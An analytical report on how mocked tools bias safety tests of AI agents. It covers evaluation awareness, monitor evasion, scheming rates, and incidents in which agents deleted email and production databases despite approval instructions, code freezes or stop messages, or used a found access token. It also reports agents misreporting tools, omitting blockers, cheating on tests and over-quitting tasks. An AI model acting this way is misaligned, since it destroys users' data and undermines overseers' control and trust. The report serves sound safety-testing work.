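A language model can also write a program, called an emulator in this report, that imitates the tool and runs without the model. *MCP-Persona* builds its tools this way and tests them against the real service.

The researchers first opened test accounts on applications such as Slack and Lark, an office suite with chat and calendars. People wrote calls that should succeed, and a model altered them into calls that should fail, for instance by omitting a required field or combining contradictory values. The researchers sent all the calls to the real service, then gave the calls and responses to a model, which wrote Python code to reproduce the service's behaviour. The code keeps its data in a structured file, so a calendar event created in one call is still there on the next.

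To check the result, they took 50 real calls to Lark's 14 tools, 25 successful and 25 failed. They worked out what data must have existed before each call and loaded it into the simulated tool, so that a call wouldn't fail merely because a user was missing. They also tested a version built from the documentation alone.

| | Built from documentation | Built from real calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Lark on success or failure | 29 of 50 (58%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
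| Accepts a call that Lark rejected | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| Rejects a call that Lark accepted | 13 of 25 (52%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The second row is a proper false-positive rate, unlike ToolEmu's 31.2%, because the sample includes calls that really failed. The wording of the responses was also much closer to Lark's, with the score on METEOR, a 0-to-1 measure of text similarity, rising from 0.32 to 0.87.

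In a safety test, wrongly rejecting a valid call may be worse than wrongly accepting an invalid one, which *MCP-Persona* treats as the most harmful error. Harmful calls are often valid, so a simulated tool that rejects half of all valid calls will block many harmful actions that the real service would have carried out. Accepting invalid calls is more of a problem when testing an undo control, because its restore request might succeed in the test but fail on the real service.

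The evidence is encouraging but limited. With one error in 25, the true rate of wrongly accepted calls could plausibly be as high as 20%. The comparison also covers only one application. Most importantly, it scores only whether the call succeeded and how the response read. A simulated tool that reported success and then updated the wrong calendar event would still get a perfect score.

### Looking real and being correct

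A simulated response is realistic if an observer can't tell it from a real one. It is correct if the real service, given the same starting data and the same call, would have returned the same response and stored the same result.

Suppose the mail agent searches for invoices. The worker's mailbox contains three, and the simulator returns three different ones with believable companies and amounts. All three are wrong, but a discriminator without access to the mailbox has no basis for identifying them as simulated, because many people have invoices like these. In principle, a simulator could reach 50% on OpenAI's test without returning the right data for any account.

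If every simulated response were correct, with the right format and delay, the transcript would be the same as a real one, and no discriminator could tell the two apart better than chance. A realism test can therefore give good evidence that something is wrong, but only weak evidence that the stored data is right.

Realism is still the right goal for some purposes. OpenAI wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, using runs that the model wouldn't recognise as tests. For that, the agent mostly needs to see the sort of thing it would see in real use. Invented invoices are good enough for this purpose, but not for testing whether a control can restore the invoice that the agent deleted.

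### A deletion that only looks right

Suppose the agent uses a company mail service that keeps deleted messages in a bin for 30 days. The worker approves deleting message 101, a newsletter. The real service and the simulated tool both return "Message 101 moved to bin", but they store different data.

| Stored data | Before | Real service | Simulated tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of message 101 | Inbox | Bin | Nowhere |
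| Time of deletion | Empty | 10:42 | Missing |
| Date of permanent removal | Empty | 30 days later | Missing |
| Messages in the inbox | 40 | 39 | 39 |
| Entry in the service's log | None | One | None |

This invented example follows the pattern in *EnvSimBench*: the simulator gives the right response and makes the most obvious change, but leaves out the extra record. If the agent lists the inbox again, it sees 39 messages and no number 101, and nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

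The damage to a test depends on whether the control relies on the stored data.

| Control under test | What happens in the simulated run | Is the test still useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before deletion | The call waits for the worker, and a rejected call never reaches the tool | Yes |
| Rule against deleting over 20 messages in one call | The rule reads only the request | Yes |
| Log kept by the agent's own software | It records the request before the tool answers | Yes |
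| Instruction to ask when unsure | The agent reacts to what the simulator has shown it | Partly |
| Limit on deletions per hour, counted from the service's log | The log is empty, so the limit never applies | No |
| Undo | There is no message in the bin to restore | No |
| Audit using the service's log | The deletion has left no trace | No |

The hourly limit and the audit would both fail this test and work on the real service, so they are false alarms.

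The result of the undo test can depend on whether code or a language model simulates the tool. Code that looks up message 101 in the stored data finds nothing, so the test raises a false alarm. A language model will quite likely reply "Message 101 restored", because the conversation shows that the message went to the bin. It may even add the right subject line from an earlier search. The undo control then passes the test even though no message was restored.

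A tester can check whether a deleted message was really restored by putting a random string in its body that neither the agent nor the simulating model sees before the deletion. After the restore, the tester looks for that string, which only a tool that really stored the message can return. Checking with another simulated call doesn't help, because the same model answers from the same conversation.

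The instruction in the fourth row is similar to a control that Bonagiri and colleagues tested entirely on ToolEmu's simulated tools. They told agents they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Across 12 models, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly.

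Errors in stored data have a limited effect on this result. An agent that quits early makes few simulated tool calls, and every condition used the same simulated tools, so the comparison between prompts is reasonably sound. The small drop in helpfulness is harder to generalize to real use, because all 144 tasks are deliberately vague and risky, the conditions in which quitting makes most sense, and the adversarial emulator makes them riskier still. An agent that quits 72% of these tasks might also quit many ordinary ones, but ToolEmu includes no ordinary tasks to test this.

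## Do agents behave differently when tools are simulated?

An instruction to quit when unsure protects people only if the agent also follows it outside the test. Simulated tools can change an agent's behaviour for two reasons. First, the model may recognise that it is being tested, even if its output doesn't mention this. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Second, the simulated task may differ from the real one, usually by being easier, because no request times out and no file is missing.

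Suppose the mail agent has to delete 400 newsletters, and Gmail starts rate-limiting its requests halfway through. The agent may look for a faster route and find `batchDelete`, which the approval step doesn't cover. In a mock without rate limits, the agent has no reason to look for one, so it seems well behaved even though it doesn't suspect a test. In another mock, the agent may notice that all 400 messages arrived in the same minute, conclude that it is being tested, and ask for approval more carefully than it would in a real mailbox.

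Removing both causes requires giving the messages realistic dates and also adding rate limits. To find out which cause is responsible, a tester can run the task in four versions, one for each combination of suspicious or realistic dates with or without rate limits.

Neither cause changes the result of applying a fixed rule to a given tool call. They matter for controls that depend on the model's cooperation, such as instructions, and for estimates of how often agents attempt something harmful or how they go about it.

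### How well models recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each of the model's runs came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the runs in every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Some of the mislabelled production conversations were understandable mistakes, because the users were testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

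Simulated tools can't explain most of this gap. The traditional evaluations included AIME, a mathematics exam with no tools to simulate, and the detector recognised it about as reliably as the agentic coding tests. The detector's reasoning relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", and even perfectly realistic tools wouldn't remove those clues.

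The detector also had an easier job than the agent, because the researchers asked it directly whether it was looking at a test. An agent busy with a task may never consider that question. The researchers found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2–26.8% of samples from alignment evaluations and 0.018% of production conversations. "Metagaming", meaning reasoning about how somebody will oversee or score the work, appeared in 62–76% of the alignment samples and 0.12% of production conversations. The model probably recognises tests more often than its written reasoning shows, but less often than the detector does.

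To fix this, OpenAI starts from real conversations and has the new model write only the next response. All three measures of awareness then came within a factor of 2.6 of their production values. This is good evidence that realistic requests remove most of the clues, but it covers only ChatGPT conversations without file attachments. An agent that makes hundreds of simulated tool calls has many more chances to notice something odd.

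### What system cards report

Developers publish safety reports, called system cards, with new models, and several recent ones report high rates of evaluation awareness. Forkast, a trade news site, gives figures from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models. An early version of GPT-5.5 voiced awareness of an alignment test in 43% of samples, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16%. Forkast also reports 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026) gives a figure of 29% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The tests and settings may well differ, so the numbers don't establish a trend.

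OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model also got better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A fall in stated awareness, like the one from 43% to 16%, is hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without stating it. Counting such statements may also become less useful over time. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, roughly how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Forkast describes Astra's internal reasoning as more opaque.

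Awareness of being tested can change a model's results as well as its reasoning. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. This mostly makes good results harder to interpret. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

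If no run failed, that is somewhat reassuring, because it includes the runs in which GPT-6 Astra gave no sign of recognising the test. But a model that recognised the test every time without showing it could produce the same result. Repeating the test in a setting that a detector can't distinguish from real work would make silent recognition a less likely explanation.

### Obstacles that mocks leave out

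In tests of safety controls, the obstacles missing from simulated tools may matter as much as evaluation awareness, though they get less attention. OpenAI's researchers remark, while describing their tool simulator, that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment. They give no figures, but other evidence supports the remark.

The survey by Li and colleagues cites a 2026 study of scheming, which is when an agent pursues its own goals and hides this from its overseers. In that study, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. A mock environment that leaves out that tool will make the agent look almost entirely safe, even if the test data is better disguised.

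Some developers now deliberately include obstacles in their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with a broken search tool, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit that an obstacle, such as a missing file, had stopped their work. Extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced these omissions. A mock in which every file exists would have hidden both the problem and the benefit of the instructions.

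Pausing a simulation while the model decides what to do can also change test results. *RT-Safe* (2026) puts agents in a simulated physical space with moving objects and people, and compares a version that freezes during each decision with one that keeps moving. In the real-time version, the agent was bumped into 34.31 times per episode while the model was deciding, which accounted for about 84% of all collisions. These collisions can't happen in the frozen version. The ranking of models also changed. Inkling had the fewest collisions in the frozen version, while Fable had the fewest in real time.

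Agents also chose shorter moves in real time, with the share of 4-metre moves falling from 32.7% to 15.2%. The real-time prompt also encouraged shorter actions, so either the setting or the prompt could have caused this change. The extra collisions are easier to explain, because the frozen version removes the hazard. Most mocked office tools also freeze while the model is thinking, so no new mail arrives and the worker doesn't move a message that the agent is about to delete.

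### Where OpenAI's forecasts went wrong

OpenAI's study also makes a rare comparison of predicted and actual misbehaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast how often it would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by having it continue real conversations between users and GPT-5.2. After the release, OpenAI measured the actual rates.

A forecast like this can fail because the simulation differs from production, or because people's conversations have changed since the earlier model. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release period. Let *F* be the forecast rate, *S* the simulated rate on those newer conversations, and *P* the rate in production. Then

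*P*/*F* = (*P*/*S*) × (*S*/*F*)

The first factor on the right is the environment mismatch, because the model and the period are the same and only the set-up differs. The second is the effect of changed conversations. The factors can cancel out, so if *P*/*S* is 2 and *S*/*F* is one half, the forecast is right even though neither factor is 1.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast was for a large fall, but the rate tripled. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

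The researchers suspect that the 21-fold error arose mainly because they generated the simulated responses with a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves real users. They have since fixed this. Unrealistic tools may also have contributed, but the study doesn't measure how much.

The same pipeline was severely off for one tool-related behaviour but closely forecast another, lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing their results. The forecast was 198.2 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 206.8, up from 65.0 for GPT-5.2.

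The researchers tested tool simulation more directly with their simulator for Codex. When GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier runs in the simulator, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs. This is the study's best evidence that careful simulation can leave behaviour largely unchanged. But the test covered ordinary coding work, in which many commands actually ran rather than being simulated, and it didn't include runs in which a safety control had just refused something.

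### The same tasks with simulated and real tools

The most direct way to study the effect of simulated tools is to change only the tools and keep the model, prompt and task the same. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach with money transfers, but compares an agent with tools to a chatbot without them. This tests whether the ability to act changes behaviour, rather than whether the realism of the tools does.

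Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, directly compared simulated and real tools in a small pilot. Four OpenAI models each did the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with a real search engine, a Python interpreter, a calculator and file access. Gurram counted how often a model gave a confident answer without any successful tool calls.

This happened in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.6 points lower with real tools to 1.2 points higher. The overall result fell within the 10-point margin that Gurram had set in advance for equivalence.

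GPT-4.1 was the exception. It fabricated answers on 23.8% of its 80 tasks with simulated tools and 15.0% with real ones. Nine tasks produced a fabricated answer only with simulated tools, and two only with real tools. If simulating the tools made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about once in 15 tries, and testing four models gave it four chances to occur. The result justifies repeating the experiment, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 behaves differently when tools are simulated.

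A bigger problem with using this pilot as evidence about realism is that most of the runs that differed in outcome diverged before any tool ran. In 23 of the 33 task pairs with different outcomes, the model called a tool in one run but not in the other. A model that makes up an answer without calling a tool hasn't seen a tool response, so it can't have reacted to how realistic the response was. Gurram attributes most of the differences to ordinary variation between runs. Only one of the 33 pairs differed in how the tool executed.

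The pilot therefore supports only the narrow claim that replacing these tools doesn't much change how often these models skip them. It doesn't cover what agents do after a refusal, a time-out or a surprising result, and tests of stop commands or undo controls depend on that behavior. The tools were also mostly read-only and the models are old. The 10-point margin would be far too wide for rare harms, since a deletion rate could rise from 0.1% to 5% and still count as equivalent.

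Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) provide broader support for simulated tools in *Simulated Control Evaluations*. They used simulated tools to predict safety under five monitors when commands really ran, and their predictions were typically off by 3.6 percentage points.

### A more realistic workplace

*ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) made the user and the requests more realistic instead of the tools. A specially trained model plays a malicious user who asks a coding agent to carry out crimes taken from US court cases. If the agent refuses, the user rephrases the request or breaks it into smaller parts.

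Song and Qi's realism experiment tested Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran 30 tasks in the standard environment and 30 with three additions: project instructions, ordinary workplace files such as expense reports and meeting notes, and invented internal applications such as databases and file servers. A judge model scored each run from 0 to 100.

| Score | Standard | More realistic |
|---|---|---|
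| Help given with the harmful task | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Scale of harm the results could enable | 65.7 | 83.7 |
| Average of the two scores above | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| How far the agent exceeded the request | 29.6 | 55.2 |

Song and Qi conclude that realism increases the catastrophic risk of safety failures, but the average rose by only 3.8 points because one component fell by 10.4 points while the other rose by 18.0. The agent helped slightly less with the task as stated, but built things that could do more damage. The most striking result is that it went further beyond what was requested.

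The experiment can't show whether a realistic workplace made the agent less suspicious. The agent never refused in either condition, so the refusal rate had no room to fall. The details added for realism also gave the agent more to work with. An agent with a company database can build something larger than an agent without one, even if it finds both settings equally believable, and that difference would come from the changed task rather than from evaluation awareness.

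The tools also did not become more accurate. A language model wrote the applications' responses in both conditions, as in ToolEmu, so the errors in stored data that *EnvSimBench* found could occur in either. The experiment is a good reason to add realistic files to a safety test, but with one target model and 30 tasks per condition, it gives only a rough idea of how much difference they make.

### Comparing benchmarks

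Li and colleagues claim much more broadly that agents consistently show more unsafe behaviour on higher-fidelity benchmarks. If fidelity caused this, most published safety results would be too optimistic, because most of the benchmarks they survey are sandboxed.

Their main comparison, of 50–86% on the containerised OpenAgentSafety with 23.9% on ToolEmu, has problems beyond the differences in tasks and scoring. The first range covers only tasks that OpenAgentSafety classes as vulnerable to safety failures, while the second figure is for ToolEmu's safest agent. ToolEmu's models are also older.

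The survey also contains a better test of the claim, because Li and colleagues ran the same models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful requests. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide an attacker's instructions in data the agent reads. ODCV-Bench pressures agents to break rules to meet a target. The table shows unsafe rates for three of the twelve models.

| Benchmark | Setting | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4.20 |
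|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Sandboxed | 4% | 6% | 74% |
| InjecAgent | Sandboxed | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| AgentDojo | Containerised | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| ODCV-Bench | Containerised | 24% | 12% | 67% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on one containerised benchmark and 12% on the other, so the setting alone doesn't determine the result. Grok 4.20 did worse on the sandboxed AgentHarm than on either containerised benchmark.

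The two benchmarks with hidden instructions offer the fairest comparison, and they support the claim better. All twelve models had a higher unsafe rate on AgentDojo than on InjecAgent. But the benchmarks also use different attacks, and an attack's wording can greatly change the unsafe rate. Li and colleagues had to use InjecAgent's stronger version because the basic one produced rates near zero for most models.

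The four benchmarks' safety rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. If low fidelity simply hid a share of the unsafe behaviour, the safest models on one benchmark should still have tended to be the safest on the others. The benchmarks seem to measure largely separate things, so subtracting one benchmark's score from another's is a poor way to measure the effect of fidelity.

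Li and colleagues suggest that agents look safe in low-fidelity settings partly because they cannot finish a harmful task, an effect known as "security by incompetence". The phrase comes from WASP, the only benchmark Li and colleagues class as live, where attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. The effect is therefore not specific to mocked environments.

RAS-Eval, another benchmark in the survey, can run with simulated or real tools, so it could test the claim properly. But Li and colleagues report only a single average attack success rate, 73.4%, and don't compare the two modes.

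### Which way the bias runs

On balance, the evidence suggests that mocked tests make agents look safer than they are. It is strongest where the mock removes a hazard or an opportunity, as when *RT-Safe* freezes the environment or when an agent stops scheming because a tool is missing. Evaluation awareness plausibly has the same effect, but this is less certain because the evidence that models recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence on how much this changes the results.

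OpenAI's forecasts also tended to be too low. For GPT-5.4, they underestimated the actual rate in 12 of the 20 categories, overestimated it in 7 and matched it in 1. That split could easily be chance, but all five errors of more than twofold were underestimates. Changed conversations and the faulty sampling pipeline contributed to the errors, so the errors are only indirect evidence about simulated tools.

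Tests can also overstate the risk. In a June evaluation, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Real work seldom contains a hidden answer, so some of this behaviour may appear only in tests. METR adds that the harness's prompts can influence cheating rates. ToolEmu's adversarial emulator can overstate the risk too.

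A low rate of unsafe behaviour in a mocked test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave safely with real tools. A harmful route that an agent finds in a mock is usually worth fixing if the same route exists in production. But there is no basis for multiplying mocked rates by a single correction factor, because in the same set of OpenAI forecasts the right factor would have been 21 for calculator hacking and 1.04 for lying about tools.

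## Which controls worked in tests and failed on real systems?

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, even though she had told it to wait for her approval. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Such an incident can help in judging mocked tests only if the record shows what the control was and how the earlier setting differed from the real one.

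### Yue's inbox and context compaction

Yue was using OpenClaw, one of the two harnesses whose enforcement *ClawsBench* compared. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she says she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost the instruction in the process.

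A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session nears this limit, the harness makes room by context compaction. As OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026) described it shortly before the incident, the harness summarises the older part of the conversation and keeps the recent messages intact. The model then sees only the summary and those messages, so an instruction from the start of a long session is lost unless the summary includes it.

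The explanation of the cause relies on Yue's account, which doesn't quote the summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports another suggested cause, that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but added, "Maybe I missed something".

The small inbox was probably a real mail account used for testing, with few messages. The mail service behaved realistically, but the conversation never got long enough for OpenClaw to summarise it.

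In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the case with a mocked inbox of 460 emails. They told an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest deletions and wait for approval before acting. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the harness compacted it, and a scripted user told the agent to keep going but approved no deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards.

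The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), which fits Yue's explanation. The overall deletion rate of 30% is less precise than it looks, because the 100 sessions continue from only 20 summaries, each used five times. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions, once after writing its own approval-like statement, so losing the instruction wasn't the only problem.

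A better mock, mainly a larger one, could therefore have revealed the failure. The 460 emails came to about 157,000 tokens, so an inbox of similar emails would need nearly 300 to reach the 100,000-token limit. A tester using 50 emails would not trigger compaction, however many times they repeated the task.

Testers can also lower the context limit instead of building a huge inbox. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, forced compaction in nine fairly short tasks on seven models. No model broke a rule that was still in its full context, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. In a separate comparison, violations rose from 7% when summaries were limited to 300 words to 28% when they were limited to 15, so a forced test needs the same summary settings as production.

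The rule's location mattered too. With three of the models, Chen found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. When the user had stated the rule in the conversation, as in Yue's test, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points.

A test that scores only task completion can miss failed controls. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied how early a harness compacted coding agents' conversations into summaries. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But on a benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average. The agents could reread their work from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

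OpenClaw has since changed how it compacts history. According to its *Compaction* page, when the history is too long to include in full, OpenClaw now reserves a share of the summarising model's space for the user's older messages. The page still warns that older details and pending requests can be lost.

### The stop messages

Yue also used her phone to try to stop the agent. She sent "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands until she reached the computer and killed its processes.

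OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* offers a likely explanation. Before the change, the stop control recognised only the command "/stop" and six exact words, such as "stop" and "abort". None of Yue's messages matched. The change added two of her three phrases, and release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published within days of the incident list the third. Neither document names Yue, so the connection is an inference, but the three matching phrases make it likely.

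This control passed its tests, which checked that each of the six words stopped the agent and that "hello" didn't. Because the developers tested the words on their own list, they couldn't discover that the list was too short. Somebody else could have found the gap by typing what they would write in a panic, even without a mail service or a large inbox.

It's less clear whether a recognised stop message would have ended a command already running. One of the agent's commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". A mock that deletes instantly, like Azurite, can't test this.

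OpenClaw could also enforce approval through "exec approval", a step mentioned in its earlier release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) that holds shell commands for a person to review. Compaction can erase instructions from the conversation, but not this step, because it is part of the software around the model. Yue doesn't say whether she had exec approval switched on.

### An undo that worked only on the dashboard

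On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The database was hosted by a company called Railway. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. It sent a single request, and the production data was gone nine seconds later.

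Crane blames the agent for breaking its written safety rules and quotes its long confession. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to a question. The rule quoted in the confession forbids destructive commands in git, a program for managing code, and doesn't mention storage volumes.

The undo control is more informative for testing. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, that Railway's dashboard let customers reverse a volume deletion for 48 hours. The API, which programs and agents use, deleted volumes immediately with no way to undo it. Anyone who tried the undo on the dashboard would have seen it work. Gmail's "trash" and "delete" calls differ in much the same way.

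Railway's staff already knew that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. Eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong volume by hand through the API. An employee explained the bypass in a reply to antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, and said that the API's documentation described the deletion as permanent. A mock built from that documentation would have shown that the deletion couldn't be undone, but one built from Railway's page about volumes, which described the 48-hour window, would have given a false pass.

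Railway's tests may also not have covered outside agents that call its API directly. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as replying, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Cooper didn't say which evals he meant. If he meant the continuous tests that Abdelwahab describes, they covered only Railway's own agent, which has a fixed set of tools and holds destructive operations for the user to review.

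The other feature of the live system that mattered was the token, which Crane had created to manage web domains without knowing it could delete volumes. The two sides disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens, but agree that this one gave far more access than the job needed. A clean test container wouldn't have held the file with the token, so the agent might have asked for help instead. Testers can plant a similar token to see whether an agent uses it, but they have to search the real machine to find out whether a real token has been left there.

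Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) confirms that Railway recovered the data. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to its API, which soon confused another user. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that deletions weren't working and kept repeating them because the volumes still appeared in the list. An agent that checks the list after deleting something could also keep repeating the deletion. Testing against a mock of the old API would now show a problem with the undo control that the real API no longer has.

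### Test settings that reached real data

The opposite mistake is to believe an agent is working on a safe copy when its tools reach the real service. Something close to this happened to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, in July 2025, during a 12-day experiment with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant it should change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database.

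The freeze was an instruction, and no earlier test of it appears in the accounts of the incident. A test on a mocked database might have shown the agent ignoring the freeze, but it couldn't have shown that the development agent had access to production data, because the mock would have replaced that connection. Someone had to check which database the agent's credentials opened. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by separating development and production databases automatically and building a planning-only mode that keeps the agent away from live code.

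Replit's agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin later reported, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". The agent's mistake is a good reason to test a control rather than accept an agent's description of it. The Stack dismissed the whole affair as largely a social media storm, which seems too generous to Replit, since Masad himself called the deletion unacceptable.

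PocketOS had a similar problem with separation. The agent's task was in staging, and it wrote in its confession that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Neither case involved a mocked tool in the strict sense, as an unmarked call in a Chronicle replay would.

### When there was nothing to test

Some incidents are poor evidence against mocks because nobody had installed a control that could have stopped them. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes letting Claude Code run Terraform in February 2026. Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists what it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left the state file for his online course platform on an old computer, so Terraform acted as if the live system did not exist and started creating duplicates.

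While the agent was removing the duplicates, Grigorev copied the old files over. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with the one that listed the live system, and then ran `terraform destroy`. Grigorev didn't stop it, because he thought it was still removing duplicates. The command deleted the live database and servers, along with the database's automatic snapshots.

Grigorev says the incident was his fault. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects' infrastructure separate, and he had declined to save perhaps $5–10 a month. The only safeguard left was the nightly backup. It had run, according to AWS's event log, but Grigorev had never fully tested a restore. AWS support found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now runs every Terraform command himself, and an automated job restores a copy of the database each night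 and checks that it answers a query.

The table separates the controls in these incidents by whether software enforced them and what a mock could have revealed.

| Control | Enforced by software? | Why it seemed adequate | Could a better mock have shown the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's approval instruction | No | Weeks of use on a small inbox | Yes, with enough mail to trigger compaction |
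| OpenClaw's stop words | Yes | Tests of the six listed words | Yes, with other people's wording |
| Railway's 48-hour undo | On the dashboard only | It worked there | Yes, if it copied the API's behaviour |
| PocketOS's staging environment | Not against this token | The task was in staging | Only if the tester knew about the token |
| Replit's code freeze | No | No test on record | The disobedience, but not the access to production |
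| Grigorev's backups | Yes, but not protected from deletion | The log showed a backup each night | Only if it also deleted the snapshots |

Better testing and better controls complement each other. If Yue had tested a large mocked inbox and seen deletions in 30% of sessions, rewording the instruction would have been a poor response, because repeating it still left deletions in 13% of sessions. The sensible fix would have been to make the software hold each deletion for approval. The software already enforced the stop-word control, so a better test would have led directly to the repair.

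### How often controls fail

Yue's case shows that an approval instruction can fail on a large inbox, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people gave an agent a similar instruction and had no trouble. Wang and colleagues measured a rate, but only for one model, one inbox and one way of writing the summary.

Publicity also skews which failures become known. Yue, Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses on X, and reporters covered them. The customer who had lost data through the same Railway call eleven days before PocketOS did got only one reply on a support forum.

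Incidents also can't show how many failures mocked tests prevented. If a developer discovers in a mock that the approval step misses "batchDelete" and fixes it, no mail disappears. If a team's mocked tests catch 95 of 100 faults, only the other five can cause an incident, so outsiders may conclude that the tests are useless. Counting the 95 would require the team's records of what it found and fixed before release.

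## What must a live conformance test check?

A live conformance test checks whether the backend and the control behave as the mocked tests assumed. It runs on the real service, usually through a test account, to find mistakes in the mock. For example, a mock built from Railway's page about volumes would have had an undo that the real API lacked.

"Behave as assumed" needs a precise definition, or a tester can explain away any inconvenient difference. Jan Tretmans, a software testing researcher, introduced a definition called input-output conformance, or ioco. As Janssen and Tretmans explain in *Matching Implementations to Specifications* (2019), a system conforms if it produces only outputs that its specification allows in the same situation.

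### The mock as the specification

Let the mock *s* be the specification and the live service *i* the implementation. A trace σ is a sequence of calls and responses, such as "delete message 123, success, list the bin". Write out(*x* after σ) for the set of responses that *x* might give next. The live service conforms to the mock if, for every trace σ that the mock allows,

out(*i* after σ) ⊆ out(*s* after σ)

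A live conformance test must check that the mock could give every response the live service might give. If the live service gives a response that the mock could not, nobody has tested the control against it.

When a live test finds a violation, the tester adds the missing response to the mock and reruns the control's tests. In ordinary testing, somebody should fix the implementation instead, but here the implementation is Gmail, and Google won't change it to match a mock.

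A live service conforms if the mock can return every response the service does, even if the mock can also return others. For example, the mock might sometimes return a rate-limit error that the live service never does. The extra error might cause a false alarm, but it doesn't leave the control untested. However, a careless tester could make any service conform by using a mock that might return anything. Conformance is therefore useful only if the tester has run the control against every response the mock can return.

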